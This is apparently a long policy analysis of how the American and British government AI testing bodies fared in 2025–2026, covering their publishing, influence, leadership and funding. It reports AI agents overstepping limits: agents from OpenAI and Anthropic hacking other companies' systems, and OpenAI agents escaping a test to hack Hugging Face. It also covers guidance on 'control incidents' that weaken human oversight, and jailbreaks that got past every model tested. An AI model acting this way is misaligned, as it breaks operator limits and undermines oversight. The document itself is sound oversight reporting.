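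If the pause was meant to last only until the government had new rules for testing, it should have been short. Trump's order required a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* quotes a White House official as saying that it was finished on time. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House briefed companies on the framework but planned not to publish it. Semafor pointed out that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. In November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. The pause therefore seems to have continued after the framework was finished, although agencies may still have been carrying out other parts of the order.

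But "stopped publishing" is too strong. The assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so the centre must have released it more than five weeks after the Journal's report. It also contains findings about American models. For example, in a test of turning known flaws in Chrome into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%.

This has at least two possible explanations. Officials may have exempted reports on Chinese models, which would fit Lutnick's instruction to study foreign rivals. This report was also hardly embarrassing, because the leading American models came out ahead. Alternatively, officials may have relaxed the pause for a time in July. The terms of the halt are not public, so the first explanation seems likelier to me only because it needs fewer assumptions.

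### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

In mid-June the Commerce Department limited Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to American citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, came out a day later, according to the newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Pre-deployment testing should help to determine whether a new model is too dangerous to release widely, so the episode is a good test of the centre's influence.

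The centre had a small part in the decision. Transformer attributed it to a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. None of the seven officials Politico named as taking part in the early discussions worked for the centre or for NIST. Fall received a briefing on what the model could do, and the following Monday he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

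OpenAI's next model went through a similar process. The White House asked the company to limit the release to government-approved users, as Semafor reported in *White House limits OpenAI model release*. According to Transformer, the centre was again peripheral to the decisions to delay GPT-5.6 and then approve it.

In all the available accounts, technical findings counted for less than access to the president. But export controls involve foreign policy as well as technical risk, and an evaluator can be useful without making the final decision. The centre's tests may also have shaped what officials believed about Mythos in ways that were not reported. Transformer reported that the centre was expected to be "crucial" to the voluntary standards the White House was then preparing, which suggests its role would grow.

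### A third name and a new kind of guidance

Trump's order of 29 September on the term "super intelligence" applies to official communications and to documents that are not statutes, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST updated its AI topic page, *Super intelligence*, on 30 September. It is unclear exactly when the centre was renamed, but it was using the name CAISSI by 16 October.

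This renaming changed much less than the one in 2025. On its website NIST lists the same six tasks that Lutnick gave the centre, with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few small edits. For example, in 2025 the Department of Commerce told the centre to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory on American dominance of international standards, and the list now has "NIST staff" in place of the laboratory. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses human ability. The administration uses the term for AI in general, so the new name does not mean that the centre has turned to studying such systems.

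The document of 16 October matters more for the centre's mandate. The centre wrote it with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. Its main subject is the "SI control incident", in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that break the operator's limits or weaken human oversight.

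National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from an ordinary cyber-attack, in which the computer system is the target. If an attacker hides instructions in a text and the agent obeys them, that does not count as a control incident, because someone did instruct the agent.

The advice is fairly strict. Companies should give agents only the access they need and connections only to approved destinations, and expect them to find and exploit mistakes in the controls. After an incident, staff should check that monitoring and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting the agents. Companies should also share details of incidents and near misses with the centre and the NSA, although The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* makes clear this is a request.

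Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks" left open whether the centre may work on loss of control. By October that risk was easier to call demonstrable, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The centre has now helped to write federal guidance on loss of control, which helps to settle the question.

The guidance also shows that the centre can still publish general advice, which is different from publishing its test results for a particular company's model. The tenth practice asks companies to tell the public about control incidents as early as feasible, where appropriate. The centre gave this advice four months after officials had reportedly told it to keep its own assessments private.

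In early November NIST published a report on its May workshop, which more than 400 people attended. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to revise the agency's main guide to incident response and write separate advice on autonomous agents. NIST as a whole is leading this work, so it would probably continue even if the centre lost more staff.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

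On the day of the naming order, leading AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They agreed to let "independent auditors" assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to prevent their tools from breaking into other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Associated Press reported that the administration has not explained how it will monitor the accord.

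The accord makes the centre's purpose less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit group that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing has if the largest companies are also encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire outsiders. A company can dismiss a hired evaluator or limit what it sees, but it can also limit what it shows the centre, because the centre's agreements are voluntary too. The centre's advantages are that the companies do not pay it and that it can draw on government specialists.

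On 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), Trump created a group to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and Wiles. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department.

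The group's work overlaps with the centre's. Trump told the group to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, while the centre's task list still lists the centre as industry's "primary point of contact". The centre is also supposed to work with other agencies on evaluations. The group reports directly to the president, so it will probably prevail where the two disagree. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that the appointments of Clayton and the Pentagon's technology chief frame model safety as a matter of national security that needs secrecy. He thinks this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

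### Reporting to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that the arrangement will politicise the centre's work, and that someone could alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. The Brennan Center had raised a broader version of this worry in June, when *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI. The events of April and June support the critics, but they also show that the White House did not need a reporting line to remove a director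 or stop a report. The new arrangement could let the White House influence findings before the staff have finished them. Because the arrangement is informal, Congress may also struggle to establish who asked for a change.

Others see a chance for the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money, since Congress gives it only about $10 million a year. The Mythos episode supports this view, because the White House made the important decisions and the centre's findings had little effect there, though direct contact might have helped. But if the White House wanted a stronger centre, it would probably appoint a permanent director, and the post was still vacant when the Associated Press published its report.

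Both sides could be right, because the centre could gain the attention of senior officials and lose its independence at the same time. Its publications would be the best evidence of whether it is still independent. If it could again publish findings that embarrass an American company, the fear of politicisation would be much weaker.

The midterm elections of 3 November came too late to affect any of this, and the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. In late November the latest news on the centre's website was still the GLM-5.2 assessment.

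### How the centre scores on the seven components

The table separates claims that officials or documents confirm, or that news organisations state as fact, from claims that depend on anonymous sources.

| Component | Confirmed or reported as fact | Dependent on anonymous accounts | Condition in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Still part of NIST, under a third name | Nothing important | Kept |
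| Mandate | Same six tasks, plus guidance on agents that escape control | Nothing important | Kept, and wider in practice |
| Money | About $10 million a year | Nothing important | Kept, but small |
| Staff | Burns dismissed, Fall resigned, no permanent director | The motive for dismissing Burns | Weakened |
| Model access | Agreements with three companies; tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models with some safeguards off | That testing continued as before into July | Kept, at least until the summer |
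| Freedom to publish | GLM-5.2 assessment in July, general guidance in October | The instruction to stop publishing assessments | Restricted, to an unclear extent |
| Influence | Joint guidance with the NSA and CISA | The small part in the Mythos and Fable decision; the request to report to the White House | Weak, and possibly changing |

The score for publication depends more on anonymous sources than it may seem. Four months passed between the GLM-5.2 assessment and late November, but that gap alone is weak evidence of a halt, because about five months passed between the evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro and nobody reported a halt then. The Journal's account is better evidence because it has held up. A Republican senator took it seriously enough to write to the White House, and the Associated Press repeated its central claim as fact five months later.

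## What has happened to the British institute since February 2025?

The British institute kept its staff, its tests and its freedom to publish after the renaming. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he immediately abolished its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. By the end of November he was quoting the institute's directors to a committee of MPs. No previous prime minister had given the institute so much attention, but it still has no legal powers, and other MPs have begun to ask whether that is good enough.

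### From Peter Kyle to Andy Burnham

Peter Kyle, who had renamed the institute, later became business secretary, and Liz Kendall replaced him as technology secretary. The change had little visible effect on the institute. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which was to appear regularly, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute reported that its testers had needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models, but several hours in a later one. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

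The institute could also publish quickly. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model. AISI released its findings six days later, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile that ran in The Indian Express.

In July Burnham took over from Keir Starmer, also of the Labour Party. Burnham dismissed Kyle, Kendall left the government, and Jonathan Reynolds became business secretary with added responsibility for science, as Jones reported in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* (2026). Burnham abolished the department and the post of technology secretary. He gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at Cabinet meetings, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*.

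### Which department holds it now?

The Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July 2026, lists the institute among the responsibilities moving to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. At the end of November the institute's website was still out of date, describing the institute as "a research organisation within the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology".

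Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, said instead that the institute was under a new unit in Number 10. He probably meant the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which Burnham created to house Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to. This office also contains a new AI Taskforce, which is unrelated to the 2023 taskforce that the institute grew out of. Later events fit the fact sheet. In September the Cabinet Office announced a change in the institute's leadership, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson defended the institute in the press.

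It is harder to say which minister is in charge. Narayan holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department, and Ball doubted he would oversee the institute day to day. MPs treat him as the responsible minister and copy him into their letters to the institute.

Many people who knew the old department well thought Burnham had made a mistake. Dunlop argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, that Burnham had broken up the department just after it had got through the disruption of being created. Matt Clifford, who had advised both Starmer and Rishi Sunak on AI, called the plan "a big mistake" because it would tie up senior officials at a critical time. A joint letter from the industry bodies techUK and the Startup Coalition named the institute among the projects at risk, according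 to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders*. Ian Hogarth, still the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when ministers reorganise them at random. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites industry estimates that the upheaval could take six months.

So far the institute seems to have avoided the worst of this. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release in early September, about six weeks after the reorganisation. The available staff figures do not suggest an exodus either. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in May, and Narayan spoke in October of "over a hundred" technical experts. A few important people could have left without changing such round numbers, though the collapse of a team would have shown.

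The move has mixed consequences for the institute's durability. The Cabinet Office gives it easier access to the prime minister and to other departments. But in its old department it answered to a Cabinet minister whose main job was technology, and who therefore had an obvious reason to defend it in arguments over money and priorities. It now depends more on the interest of the prime minister, who has many other responsibilities. Burnham is interested in the institute, but his successor may not be. The reorganisation was also fast, and a later prime minister could move the institute again just as quickly, or divide it up.

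### The directors and Jade Leung

Hogarth has remained chair under three prime ministers from two parties, but the directors have changed more often. An interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. That background fit the new emphasis on security, though an interim appointment is weak evidence of a lasting change. Henry de Zoete was director by early September 2026, and by November he shared the post with Nate Burnikell.

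The most important departure, though a partial one, was that of Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. On 23 September the government announced that she would give up both full-time jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She would become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government promised to appoint a new adviser but did not name a new chief technology officer.

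Leung had helped build the institute's technical research, so it has lost some of her time as well as a direct link to Burnham. Unlike Collin Burns, whom the White House removed from the American centre, she kept a role in the institute, and Burnham publicly thanked her for her work.

The Mint opinion article *AI oversight* reports that many of the institute's technical staff took a pay cut to join from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They may stay because they believe in the work, which would make them less sensitive to pay but more sensitive to any sign that a minister is interfering.

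### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026 the two directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI. The government published their letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). It was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. AI companies already use their models to help make the next ones, and the directors thought this trend was accelerating. They wrote that the prospect of systems improving themselves had "come a lot closer in recent months", a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

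They concluded that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but stressed that they were "highly uncertain" about this. They were more definite that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays a Politico report, they added that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun. If so, a government that waits for clear proof may have little time to act.

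The institute's own tests are one reason for the directors' concern. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI systems can complete on their own was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate had fallen to less than five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. These figures cover only cyber tasks, so they don't measure how close AI is to improving itself, but they suggest that safeguards have less time to catch up.

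Burnham presented the directors' conclusion on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He quoted it in full, including the words about uncertainty, and had asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. 10 Downing Street says the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and that other governments may draw on its expertise.

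The letter can explain only part of this, because some of the programme was older and a prime minister doesn't usually plan a Cabinet committee overnight. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) had already called AI "a central focus" of the G20 presidency and given the institute a significant role in technical standards. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. A cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he suspected AI tools had helped to carry out, had forced services offline the week before. The letter probably put into writing advice that the institute had already given, at a time when Burnham had several other reasons to act on it.

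That is still considerable influence. He relied on the institute for his central claim, and the same officials will now draft the standards he takes abroad. The American centre had far less influence over the decisions on Mythos.

This influence is limited, since companies still cooperate voluntarily and the public read the letter because Burnham wanted them to. A prime minister who disliked the directors' conclusions could have kept the letter private, and the institute has not yet had to publish a warning against a prime minister's wishes.

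### Is the institute still fit for purpose?

Taylor (2026) asked this question in October in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, an article in the parliamentary magazine The House, and described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder. Doubts about the institute concern its lack of powers, its reliance on companies' goodwill and its closeness to ministers.

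The institute's lack of powers became harder to ignore after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what rules existed for reporting such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The institute also cannot impose a common safety threshold. MPs on the business committee heard that developers apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

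Access that depends on goodwill can also end for reasons unrelated to the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute has been "highly effective", but warn that it can no longer take privileged access for granted, because developers withheld new models from it for 17 days that autumn at the White House's request.

The institute's closeness to ministers is a more recent problem. Until the end of September, one person was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser. This probably helped the institute's findings reach Burnham, but it could also make it harder for outsiders to tell a scientific judgement from a political one. The institute has been slower to answer Parliament. Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, asked in July to meet it. He had no confirmation until September, when the institute offered a date on which MPs would be away. Byrne (2026),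 in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The upheaval of that summer may explain the delay, but an institute without a statute especially needs MPs' support.

Mint reports that the institute's staff have signed strict non-disclosure agreements and that many of them privately want the government to intervene more in AI. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* makes no policy recommendations. The people who know most about the weaknesses of voluntary testing therefore have little opportunity to argue publicly for something stronger. This restraint is defensible, because companies might share less with testers who campaigned for laws against them, and opposition parties might see the institute as partisan.

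The government replies that its critics misunderstand the institute's job. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to Parliament in April, Narayan (2026) said that the institute's role is to build evidence to inform government decisions, and that regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them. In LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson called it the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally" and pointed to its test of GPT-6 Astra. The New York Times reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models, told the paper that companies try to fix the problems and report back. Voluntary cooperation has therefore led to fixes, at least while companies wanted to cooperate.

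Ministers have also become more open to regulation. In August Narayan said he would look at compulsory testing before release if it became the right way to keep the public safe, according to ITPro's *Reports*. By October he was promising to "legislate wherever necessary", although the government has not yet introduced an AI bill. In the same speech he defended institutions with technical expertise by recalling the first factory inspectors of 1833. He explained that Parliament's earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. The comparison also supports his critics, because Britain's AI inspectors, unlike the factory inspectors, have no law to enforce.

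Another defence is that no one is better placed to do the testing. Mint argues that the institute has no commercial conflicts of interest and is at a safe distance from Silicon Valley. This is true of the institute, but not of everyone involved in British AI policy. Clifford, for example, has accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

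Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to make the institute less dependent on early access to models by giving it more to do. They want Inspect, its free software for testing models, to become the standard tool of a British industry that checks AI systems for a fee. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use it. The institute would also help define what firms in this industry must be able to do before they work on critical infrastructure, and would develop ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. None of this requires a company to hand over an unreleased model. But some of it would go beyond the institute's remit as a research body, so ministers would have to widen its mandate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching its staff.

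The critics disagree about what should replace the present arrangement. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues that the institute should itself become the regulator, because it already has the expertise. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a separate regulator with the power to stop a release, while the institute supplies technical evidence. The committee's plan seems better, because developers have less reason to be frank with testers who could punish them for what they reveal, and because ministers would find it harder to pressure two bodies than one. The first reason would be weaker if the law compelled developers to give access, but even then testers would depend on the developers' engineers for explanations and technical help.

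The institute is therefore suited to the job ministers gave it in 2023, but its critics are right that Britain now needs someone who can make companies act on the institute's findings. Ministers and Parliament are responsible for that gap, which the institute could not close by testing models better.

### How the British institute scores

| Component | What has happened since February 2025 | Condition in early December 2026 |
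|---|---|---|
| Existence | Survived the abolition of its department | Kept, but still without a statute |
| Mandate | Lost bias in 2025; gained work on crime and international standards | Kept, and wider overall |
| Money | Ministers increased its budget in October 2026 | Strong |
| Staff | Over a hundred technical experts; new directors; Leung in a smaller role | Strong, with some turnover at the top |
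| Model access | Tests of Mythos and GPT-6 Astra; interrupted for 17 days in the autumn | Restored, but at the discretion of others |
| Freedom to publish | Quick findings on Mythos, a regular report, the letter of 29 November | Kept, but not tested against a hostile minister |
| Influence | The prime minister cites it and has given it work on G20 standards | Strong, without any binding effect on companies |

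The institute scores better than the American centre on staff, publication and influence, though it has also had an easier time. Burnham's arrival tested whether it could survive a new prime minister and the loss of its department, but not a government that wanted to weaken it, because Labour had only changed its leader and Burnham turned out to support the institute.

Britain's governing party has not changed since the renaming. The institute passed from the Conservatives to Labour in July 2024, but Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, so the party had good reason to keep a body that could test them. The British institute has not faced a political change nearly as difficult as Donald Trump's return to office was for the American one.

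There are some signs that the institute would have supporters in a government of another party. Sunak, the Conservative who founded it, still defends it, and told the New York Times that companies "can’t be left to mark their own homework". The business committee, which called the institute's work "invaluable", has a Labour majority, two Conservative members and two Liberal Democrats. But Sunak no longer leads his party, and a select committee cannot bind party leaders. The committee also has no members from parties other than these three.

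## How much money do the institutes have, and who can take it away?

The British institute's planned budget for the financial year that began in April 2026 was £60 million, and ministers have since promised it another £120 million. Congress gives the American centre about $10 million a year, and the centre has relied partly on a temporary loan. A British chancellor can change the institute's budget almost alone, whereas Congress and the White House share control of the American centre's budget.

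### The £240 million and the extra £120 million

The British government promised the institute £240 million in the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years. The money was part of £2 billion for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published plans to spend £66 million on the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). The £66 million often quoted as the annual budget is for the year that ended in March 2026 and is not part of the £240 million.

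This was a planned cut of 9% in cash, and inflation would make it larger. DSIT described the money as enough to "maintain current operations", but its total research budget was growing faster than inflation. Of the nine organisations and programmes it listed, only two were due to receive less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. These were the AI Security Institute and Britain's contribution to European research programmes, which fell partly because a temporary scheme was ending. Over the same period, the research funder ARIA would go from £184 million to £400 million. So in 2025 ministers wanted to keep the institute but did not plan for it to grow.

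That changed in October 2026, when the chancellor, John Healey, announced "an additional £120 million" for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security (2026) confirms that the sum was in his Budget of 28 October. The Treasury's announcement gives no period for the money, although it gives one for some smaller items in the package, such as £23 million over three years for a new institute on the economics of AI.

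If Healey spreads the £120 million evenly over the three remaining years of the settlement, the institute will have £100 million a year, two-thirds more than planned. If he spends it all in one year, the institute will have £180 million that year and then drop back to £60 million, which would make it hard to hire permanent staff. "Additional" suggests that the money comes on top of the £240 million, but the Treasury could still have taken it from another programme. In either case, it far exceeds the £24 million that the institute stood to lose over four years by dropping from £66 million to £60 million a year.

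The same Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. This is close to the institute's work on loss of control. The unit may ease some of the demands on the institute, but it may also compete for the same few specialists.

### Ten million dollars and a loan

Congress gave the American institute its first appropriation, up to $10 million, in the 2024 fiscal year (October 2023 to September 2024) while cutting NIST's overall budget by nearly 12%, as FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* reported. Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, asked their House colleagues for another $10 million but did not get it.

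In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund, which normally helps federal agencies improve their computer systems, awarded the institute $10 million to support its growth, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). Transformer calls the award a loan spread over two years, but Stevens called it a "one-time grant". If it is a loan, the centre may have to repay it from later budgets. Either way, the money runs out, and Stevens argued at the time that the institute needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations" instead.

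For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress again allowed the centre up to $10 million, this time under the name CAISI. The statement explaining the spending law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, sets a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI work as a whole but only a maximum for the centre's share. NIST seems to have given the centre the full amount, since NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the centre's existing budget at $11 million.

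| Period | Body | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fiscal year 2024 | American | Up to $10 million | Appropriation by Congress |
| From July 2024 | American | $10 million over two years | Technology Modernization Fund loan |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | British | £66 million | Departmental plan |
| US fiscal year 2026 | American | Up to $10 million | Appropriation by Congress |
| April 2026 to March 2030 | British | £60 million a year, £240 million in all | Four-year departmental plan |
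| From the October 2026 Budget | British | £120 million more | Announced without a period |
| US fiscal year 2027 | American | $27 million | President's request, not yet law |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | American | Roughly the 2026 rate | Stopgap law |

### Why published comparisons differ

Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the British institute had almost six times the funding of the American centre. In September, Mint compared £66 million a year with $10 million, a ratio of about nine. Both ratios are correct, but they count American funding differently. At about $1.34 to the pound, £66 million is about $88 million, which is 5.9 times the American centre's $15 million if half the loan is included, and 8.8 times the $10 million it had from Congress alone.

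Both articles, however, appeared after the year covered by the £66 million had ended. The £60 million planned for 2026/27 is about $80 million, which is 5.4 times the American figure with the loan and 8 times the figure without it. The extra £120 million could widen the gap again, and the gap would narrow if Congress grants the president's request for $27 million.

These ratios also leave out the rest of NIST's work on AI. Congress gave NIST $56 million for AI in 2026, including the centre's share, and the British institute's planned budget is only about 1.4 times that. This comparison overstates American resources for testing, because much of NIST's programme concerns measurement and standards, which have never been a main task of the British institute. But the centre can draw on NIST staff and research that its own budget does not pay for.

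### How many people does the money pay for?

The gap in staff is smaller than the gap in money. The British institute had about 100 employees in May 2026, and Transformer put its staff at more than three times the American centre's. This suggests that the centre has about 30 people, roughly as many as when Trump returned to office in January 2025. The gap in money is larger partly because the British institute gives some of its money away, for example in grants to outside alignment researchers.

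In its 2027 budget request, NIST asked for 34 new posts at the American centre, which would about double the present staff. The posts include five AI evaluations scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber work. Most of the technical posts would pay about $144,000 or $169,000 a year, far less than AI companies can pay. Only about a third of the requested increase would go on pay and benefits, and most of the rest would go on research contracts, outside services and equipment.

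Hiring may limit the centre as much as money does. In the 2025 fiscal year NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only $38.2 million and carried the rest into 2026. It had 81 AI posts but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff. These figures cover NIST's whole AI programme, not just the centre. 2025 was also the year of the threatened dismissals at NIST and the centre's renaming, so few specialists are likely to have wanted a job there.

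### Who controls the British money?

A multi-year settlement lets the institute sign longer contracts and promise research grants without waiting for annual budget negotiations. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) fixed departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028/29 and their capital budgets until 2029/30. The institute's £60 million a year runs until 2029/30.

However, the settlement is a government plan that ministers can change. DSIT called its figures a guide and kept the right to move money between years and to "deprioritise investment that is not delivering the outcomes expected". DSIT added in its 2026/27 spending memorandum that allocations could change during the year and that ministers would decide how to use any money left over. The institute's funding was a small part of DSIT's large research budget, and since moving to the Cabinet Office the institute competes with different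 programmes for money.

A chancellor can easily reopen the settlement. Healey's £120 million increased the institute's funding only 16 months after the Spending Review, and a successor could reduce it in the same way. A cut would save little, since UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, gets about 150 times as much as the institute's planned £60 million. A chancellor is therefore unlikely to cut the institute just to save money, but one who disliked its work would meet few obstacles.

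### Who controls the American money?

In the United States the president proposes a budget, but Congress decides on the money. For the 2026 fiscal year Trump asked for $831.9 million for the whole of NIST, according to NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Congress provided $1,847.1 million, including $663.2 million for projects that its members had chosen. The remaining $1,183.9 million was still 42% more than Trump had asked for and slightly more than the year before.

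Trump's request for 2027 again proposed to shrink NIST, this time to $853.9 million, but to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million. AI was the only NIST programme for which he requested an increase. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, gave the centre's new budget as $28 million. They seem to have counted the full $17 million rise in NIST's AI budget as the centre's, but almost $1 million of it is a general adjustment to existing costs (House Science Committee, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science*, 2026).

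This request is some evidence against the view that the White House simply wanted to weaken the centre. The administration sent it to Congress in April 2026, the same month it removed Collin Burns. About $11 million of the increase was for rapid testing of American and foreign models. Another $5 million was for research and "the publishing of evaluations of frontier models", and was also meant to promote AI that protects "free speech and American values". NIST set a target of eight published reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it. Two months after the request, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing such reports. The people who wrote the budget may have wanted something different from the people who ordered the halt, or the administration may have changed its mind after Mythos.

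The request would also cut related expertise elsewhere in NIST. The biotechnology programme would lose $20.4 million and the cybersecurity and privacy programme $4.5 million, although biological and cyber risks are among the main risks the centre tests models for. Congress may not rescue this work a second time. Gates and Szakal show that the House draft for 2027 gives NIST's laboratory programmes $725.4 million, slightly less than Trump requested and 14% less than in 2026. The draft gives NIST far more overall than he wanted, but the extra money is mainly for members' own projects and a manufacturing programme that he wanted to abolish.

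Congress has not yet passed a budget for 2027. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reports that the Senate had passed none of the twelve annual spending bills by late November. In September Trump signed a stopgap law that keeps most federal programmes at their 2026 funding level until 11 December (The Trucker, *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*, 2026). At its usual rate of funding, the centre would get about $2 million for the ten weeks the law covers.

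Stopgap laws protect the centre from a sudden cut, but they also delay any increase. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* calls another stopgap practically inevitable, and the White House has suggested that it run to 31 March 2027. If Congress funded the whole year this way, increases would not take effect without a specific exception, according to Mondaq's *FY2027 Federal Funding* (2026). So even with the president's support for $27 million, the centre could still receive about $10 million. If Congress instead let the money lapse after 11 December, agencies would have to send some staff home.

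The White House can also try to delay or cancel money that Congress has approved. Mondaq says agencies may have to wait for the president's budget office to release it. The president can also try a "pocket rescission", in which he asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress has to answer. The Democrats who expect to lead the spending committees from January consider this illegal, and Akin expects them to demand restrictions on it. A president could use these methods against a small centre without a public vote on its future, though nobody appears to have done so yet.

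### A cut or a standstill?

Congress has not cut the American centre's appropriation since the renaming. It allowed up to $10 million in 2024 and again in 2026, so inflation has reduced what the money buys. Over the same period the centre's work grew. (A pending bill would permit up to $20 million, but a law that permits spending does not supply the money.)

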